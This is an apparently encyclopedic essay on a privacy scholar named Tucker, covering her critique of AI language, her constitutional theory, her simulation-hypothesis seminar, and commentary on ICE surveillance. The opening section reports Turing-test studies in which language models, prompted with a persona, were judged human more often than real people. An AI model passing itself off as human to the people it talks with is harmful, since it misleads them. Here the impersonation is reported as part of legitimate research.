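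Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then chose which one was human. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited online, and the researchers analyzed 1,023 games. They told some of the language models to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. With that prompt, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 percent of games, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56 percent. With only basic instructions, the figures fell to 36 and 38 percent. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 percent of games.

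Turing predicted how often the interrogator would be right, so the percentages have to be subtracted from 100 for comparison. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, interrogators were right only 27 percent of the time, far below Turing's 70. Even without the persona they were right 64 percent of the time, though the undergraduates did better, at about 72 percent. The 70 percent mark is fairly undemanding, since interrogators were right only 77 percent of the time against ELIZA. *Who are you?* (2026) also notes that Turing meant the number as a forecast, not as the standard for passing. Tucker's phrase, "reliably mistake", sets a stricter standard, which GPT-4.5 also met.

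Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran a further experiment with 15-minute conversations in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Interrogators still chose GPT-5, with the same persona, in 59 percent of games. Knowing a lot about language models or frequently using chatbots did not make people better at spotting them.

After the persona prompt succeeded, it was still unclear whether the models had passed only because researchers had told them how. A Finnish experiment in May 2026 partly answered this by having ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role instructions. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had predicted that the model would fail in Finnish, which has less training data and a wide gap between its formal and everyday forms. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided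 three times. The sample is small, but judges did worst when they relied on style, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer.

So Tucker's forecast was wrong. By late 2026 both of Turing's predictions have come true, and the contrast between them no longer holds. The claim that people talk about machine intelligence because of marketing rather than technical progress is also weaker. Companies may still exaggerate, but someone who says a chatbot answers or decides may now be describing an experience rather than repeating an advertisement. Tucker also wrote that computers were not yet capable of anything similar to human intelligence, which is no longer tenable as a general statement about performance. Benjamin Bergen, one of the two experimenters, said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that AI can answer many questions faster and more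 accurately than people can.

None of this proves that the models think, and the Turing test is poor evidence either way. Interrogators quizzed the witnesses on knowledge and reasoning in only 12 percent of games, much less often than they made small talk. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test may measure how humanlike a system seems rather than how intelligent it is. Tucker could easily accept that conclusion, since she doubted that Turing's paper was about testing intelligence.

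The argument about responsibility does not depend on the forecast, because a state that uses software to deny someone benefits has decided to buy and use it, however capable the software is. Naming the company may matter even more when a chatbot can pass for a person, because people talking to it may not realize a company is involved.

The fourth rule is less convincing. As systems do more on their own, a writer who refuses to attribute any action to them may struggle to explain what happened, particularly if nobody chose or expected the result. Describing what the system did and then identifying the people responsible for it would be enough.

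### Constitutional authority

Tucker thanked the philosopher David McNeill for help with the ideas in *Artifice and Intelligence*. The two have also taught a course together and written a paper on constitutional law, *A Theory of Law for the Next Founding Generation*, which Georgetown Law lists as a working paper. Georgetown's online repository dates it 2023, but the abstract discusses a president's claim to have been saved by God and a wave of executive orders, so the current text dates from 2025 or later. The 2023 date probably belongs to an earlier version.

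McNeill and Tucker start from public meaning originalism, the theory that judges should read the Constitution's words as the public understood them at the time of adoption. Conservative members of the Supreme Court favor this theory, and some of its defenders present it as an account of how law changes. *Originalism as a Theory of Legal Change* argues that the rules of the founding era still bind Americans unless a lawful change has replaced them, just as an old statute stays in force until someone lawfully amends or repeals it.

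McNeill and Tucker see the Court's approach as an extreme example of a broader mistake, which they attribute to legal positivism. Positivists hold that what the law is depends on social facts, such as what officials accept as law, rather than on whether it is just. In the version McNeill and Tucker attack, constitutional law is whatever officials find when they correctly interpret authoritative sources. But the practice of those officials also determines which sources are authoritative and what counts as correct. At the highest level, then, nothing outside the officials' practice can show that they are wrong. McNeill and Tucker fear that a president or a court could use this to justify almost any new power.

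They would base constitutional authority on the citizens instead. They argue that people give themselves rights by acting as a self-governing community, not by receiving them like consumers from God or a founding document and waiting for a court to announce what they are. A constitution is legitimate, on this theory, only if people can really use their institutions and traditions to reason together about what they owe one another, and keep working toward equality before the law.

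A positivist could answer that describing where law comes from does not oblige anyone to approve of it. Someone can believe that a ruling is valid law but wicked, and organize to overturn it. The positivist might add that this is clearer than denying that the ruling is law. McNeill and Tucker have a good answer if they are worried about habits, because citizens who leave every constitutional question to judges may lose the ability to resist a bad court. But this is a claim about how people behave, which philosophical argument alone can't establish.

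Their theory also has practical difficulties. Citizens often disagree for decades, but a person facing prison or deportation needs a ruling soon. If judges give that ruling, they will keep much of the authority that McNeill and Tucker want to move elsewhere. A theory built on the obligations of citizenship also fits poorly with Tucker's earlier career, which she spent largely on behalf of people who were not citizens and mostly could not vote. For someone in ICE detention, a judge may be more useful than public deliberation. Tucker did work on campaigns for non-citizen voting, however, which suggests a broader idea of who belongs to the political community.

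McNeill and Tucker call the theory novel, but others have made similar proposals. McNamee's *Fundamental Law, Fundamental Rights, and Constitutional Time* also makes citizens, rather than judges, mainly responsible for interpreting fundamental law, as voters, as jurors and even as people who disobey the law.

Tucker's complaint about originalism closely resembles Tucker's complaint about police software. An originalist judge fixes the meaning of "cruel and unusual" at a date in the past, just as a programmer fixes the meaning of "disorder" before the first patrol goes out. In both cases Tucker thinks the people affected lose the chance to argue about what justice requires. *Artifice and Intelligence* defends human judgment in a similar way, since Tucker believes that privacy exists partly so that people can keep asking what it means to think. In all three works, though, Tucker defends judgment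 that people exercise together, with time to reconsider, which a judge hurrying through bail hearings has little opportunity to do.

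## Teaching and public speaking

Tucker is an adjunct professor at Georgetown Law, where some of Tucker's teaching covers subjects the Center investigates. Tucker also teaches people outside the law school and speaks to reporters and local campaigners.

### The practicum

Since 2020 the Center has offered law students a course on surveillance that includes work on real projects. According to the Center's *Surveillance and Civil Rights*, students have investigated how personal data held by state agencies reaches ICE. They have also worked for unnamed organizations that sue or campaign on behalf of heavily surveilled communities. The project on state data covers much the same subject as *American Dragnet*, which students helped research, but it is unclear whether any of that report began in the course.

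Georgetown's fieldwork practicums combine a weekly seminar with work at outside organizations (Georgetown Law's *Public Interest Law*). In fall 2024 this one carried six credits, two for the letter-graded seminar and four for pass/fail fieldwork (Georgetown Law's *FA24 and SP25 Practicum Course Handout*, 2024). Several other practicums in the handout gave only two credits for fieldwork, so its students presumably spent more of their time on fieldwork.

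Tucker has taught the course, as have Alvaro Bedoya, Stevie Glaberson and Korica Simon, an associate at the Center. Glaberson taught it in fall 2024 and will teach it again in spring 2027, according to Georgetown Law's *FA26 and SP27 Practicum Course Handout* (2026). So Glaberson now seems to do most of the regular teaching.

### The simulation seminar

Tucker and David McNeill also created a short Center seminar called "No, We Don't Live In A F%#*ing Simulation." They first taught it online in the summer of 2023, when almost three times as many people applied as there were places. On March 7, 2025, they taught a free one-day version in person at Georgetown, with 35 places and no livestream. Applicants did not have to be students.

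The day consisted of three 45-minute lectures, each followed by 45 to 60 minutes of discussion. Each lecture had a short reading list that combined writing by believers in the simulation hypothesis and longtermism with work from contemporary science and the history of philosophy. A three-day version has longer readings. Participants have come from more than a dozen countries and have included students, lawyers, journalists, schoolteachers, computer scientists and technology industry workers. McNeill and Tucker sometimes teach the seminar at other institutions, but as of August 2026 the Center's page listed no session after March 2025. McNeill is writing a book with the same title as the seminar.

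According to the Center's event notice, the seminar criticizes the simulation hypothesis, longtermism and artificial general intelligence (AGI). McNeill and Tucker regard all three as "pseudo-philosophical" ideas that technology companies use as propaganda. Their course description is partly an advertisement, so the lectures may well argue this more carefully.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known version of the simulation argument in 2003. Suppose that a sufficiently advanced civilization could simulate its ancestors in such detail that the simulated people were conscious. Bostrom argues that at least one of three things must then be true:

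- Almost no civilizations at our stage survive long enough to become that advanced.
- Almost no advanced civilizations run many simulations of their ancestors.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Let *p* be the share of civilizations that become advanced, *q* the share of those that run simulated histories, and *N* the average number that each of these runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the simulated share of all people is *pqN* / (*pqN* + 1). Suppose *p* and *q* are each one in a thousand and *N* is a billion. Then *pqN* is 1,000, and simulated people outnumber real ones by 1,000 to one. Bostrom thought *N* could be enormous because he estimated that a planet-sized computer could simulate all the thoughts humans have ever had in about a millionth of a second.

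Someone who accepts these numbers still has to apply them to their own case. A writer for the Prindle Institute compares this to holding a lottery ticket. If you have no special reason to think your ticket won, you should assume from the odds that it lost.

McNeill and Tucker describe the hypothesis as an argument that we are probably simulated, or at least cannot know that we are not. The stronger claim matches what Elon Musk said in 2016, that the chance of our living in "base reality" was one in billions. It matches Bostrom's view less well, since he suggested dividing confidence roughly evenly among the three possibilities.

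McNeill and Tucker's best objection is that defenders simply assert that a computer could easily replicate consciousness. Bostrom does assume that the right program would be conscious, though he openly calls this an assumption. They also point out that defenders use "simulation" loosely, as if a scientist's mathematical model were the same kind of thing as the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Neither a weather model nor a video game contains anyone who experiences anything, and Bostrom's argument depends on simulations that do. If no program can be conscious, we are not simulated, because we are conscious. But nobody knows whether a program could be conscious, so the objection is a reason to doubt the hypothesis and hardly shows that it is "cognitively empty", as they put it.

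They also say that an unfalsifiable idea cannot be a hypothesis. That is a fair objection to the idea that we live in a perfect simulation, which no observation could rule out. But Bostrom's three-way claim is more open to evidence. If physicists showed that no civilization could ever build a powerful enough computer, the argument would lose most of its interest.

McNeill and Tucker also object that defenders treat futurist hunches as a valid basis for calculating probabilities. Bostrom partly avoids this by leaving open what advanced civilizations would want to do. A harder problem is that if we are in a simulation, we learned everything we know about physics and computers inside it, so we may know very little about the computer running it.

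The course description also links to a review of David Chalmers's book *Reality+*. Philosophy Talk's *Are We Living in a Simulation?* includes an interview with Chalmers, who argues that a simulated world would still be real, so its inhabitants would not be living an illusion. McNeill and Tucker worry that such ideas weaken people's sense that the difference between the real and the fake matters, and distract them from corporate control of information. The ideas may have these effects, but that doesn't bear on whether Chalmers is right.

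Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In the 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill based his argument for it on three claims: future people matter, there could be a great many of them, and we can make their lives better. He calculated that if humanity lasted as long as a typical mammal species and kept its present population, about 80 trillion people would still be to come, or 10,000 for each person now alive. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill went further and argued that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those best for the far future.

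McNeill and Tucker call the principle that future lives matter as much as present ones "seemingly benign", but do not explain what is wrong with it. They object mainly to what longtermists conclude, for example that people should worry less about the climate and more about "self-aware superintelligent robots". They have a point that longtermists rank AI above climate change. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in 10 from AI and one in 1,000 from climate change. But the danger Ord describes requires only a very capable system whose goals conflict with ours, not robots or self-awareness. MacAskill also strongly supports investment in clean energy.

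They are similarly imprecise about uploading brains and colonizing space, which they present as longtermism's solutions. Bostrom has written about both, but MacAskill's 80 trillion people could all live on Earth in ordinary bodies. They also mention longtermism's generous funding, which may help explain why it spread through universities but doesn't weaken the argument for it.

The complaint about hunches would have worked better here. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving 80 trillion lives is worth 80,000 lives on average, so a philanthropist could prefer it to a program certain to save 50,000 people now. Nobody can estimate a probability that small with any confidence, and a slightly different guess would reverse the decision. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that depending on tiny probabilities is a problem for their view.

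McNeill and Tucker name AGI as a target in the event notice, but they do not argue against it directly there or in the course description. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns performance, so doubts about machine consciousness do not affect it. AGI is hard to dismiss as a pseudo-philosophical concept given how much skilled work AI systems can do by late 2026, though companies may well use the term to impress investors.

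### Comments, articles and talks

Tucker's comments to the press have mostly been about how immigration agencies find and identify people. On April 7, 2025, Mother Jones published an investigation by Luke O'Brien (2025) of Clearview AI, a company that matches faces against billions of images from the internet. Tucker called Clearview "a corporation that cares not at all about civil rights" and said its founders had a "potentially ideological agenda inconsistent with democracy", according to the Center's *Our Work*.

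Records behind the investigation indicate that ICE used Clearview mainly in a division that traditionally investigates crimes such as human trafficking and drug smuggling (EPIC's *The Shocking Far-Right Agenda Behind the Facial Recognition Tech*, 2025). But agents from that division also joined deportation raids during Trump's first term and were doing so again in 2025.

In May 2025 McNeill and Tucker wrote an article for Tech Policy Press about Tools for Humanity, as the Center announced on Bluesky (2025). The company, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises so that they can prove online that they are human. Two weeks later the Center posted a passage, probably from the article, criticizing the slogan "humanity first" for reducing a human being to a user, a consumer and a source of data. The need the company claims to meet is real, since chatbots can now pass for people,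 but an iris, unlike a municipal ID card, cannot be replaced if its data leaks.

Tucker still works with local campaigns. On July 15, 2025, she was scheduled to speak at a public teach-in on how to get Denver to shut off its Flock cameras, which record the license plates of passing cars. The hosts included the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Immigrant Rights Coalition, and the organizers streamed the event because they thought the lessons would apply elsewhere. Federal agents can search some license plate networks directly and have accessed others through local police, so shutting off a city's cameras also keeps future records from those agents.

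In the October 24, 2025 edition of Politico's Morning Tech newsletter, Alfred Ng asked Tucker about an ICE contract for skip tracing, a term debt collectors use for finding people who have moved away. Tucker said it was surveillance of people who are "typically hard to find in the databases that already exist". By April 2026 ICE was sending contractors as many as 50,000 names each per month, according to an American Immigration Council analysis reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The contractors also search databases, with the help of AI, and people missing from one database may still appear in another, so Tucker may have contrasted skip tracing with database searches a little too sharply.

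Tucker also took part in a panel on "Responsible AI and Privacy" at the University of Texas at Austin in November 2025.

On March 4, 2026, Tucker commented in NPR's *ICE has spun a massive surveillance web*, which collected dozens of accounts of confrontations with immigration officers. A woman who had followed an ICE vehicle in Minneapolis said an agent leaned out of a window, addressed her by name and recited her home address. She did not know how the agents had found it. Privacy advocates suspected that officers were looking up license plates in state motor vehicle records.

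Minnesota had already stopped ICE from getting its driver data through Nlets. Tucker warned that ICE could turn to data brokers such as Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis instead. Oregon's experience supports this warning, though New York's shows that a state can restrict brokers too. NPR mentioned that ICE spent $5 million on a Thomson Reuters subscription in May 2025, but the subscription was for license plate sightings, which show where a car has been and not necessarily who owns it.

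### Conferences

The Center's best-known public event is the Color of Surveillance, a conference series that began in 2016, before Tucker arrived. The first four conferences covered government monitoring of African Americans, immigrants, religious minorities, and poor and working people. The fifth was about the policing of abortion and reproduction.

The sixth, on November 18, 2024, was the first in person since 2019. The Center organized it with the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. The Ford Foundation paid for it. The Center's *The Color of Surveillance* (2024) gives the theme as "Surveillance / Resistance", which the organizers deliberately made broader than earlier themes.

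Tucker appeared in the opening session, on poetry, with the civil rights lawyer and poet Sunu Chandy and Michael Colonnese, who had won the Center's first poetry contest. The session included a short writing exercise. The organizers wrote that people in the digital era are taught to see thinking as nothing more than fast, accurate information processing, and that art is the best way to resist this. Tucker makes a similar complaint about the language of machine intelligence in *Artifice and Intelligence*.

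Other sessions were closer to the Center's investigations. Refugee and Palestinian organizers discussed surveillance of their communities. Workers who label data for technology companies described the ethical problems of helping to build surveillance systems, and how they had tried to resist. The event's organizers planned to record only the workers' session, and they streamed two others as audio only, perhaps to protect the speakers. The day ended with an experimental opera that used drones and the sounds of destroyed surveillance equipment.

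One of the Center's smaller events, a February 2025 conversation between two authors about technology and the good life, drew 25 people in person and 37 online. Since October 2025 the Center has hosted the Library of Babel Group, a network of educators who oppose technology companies' influence on education (the Center's *The Library of Babel Group*, 2025). Many of the group's members signed an open letter refusing to adopt generative AI in their teaching.

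The Center scheduled a day-long conference on "de-datafication", *Life After Data* (2026), for October 6, 2026. Datafication means turning more and more of life into data. In the announcement, the Center rejected the idea that this is inevitable and said that data centers, like the Colosseum, are "destined for ruin". That is probably true in the long run, but the Romans used the Colosseum for more than four centuries, so an ordinance like Poughkeepsie's would be more help to someone who wants less data collected about them this year.
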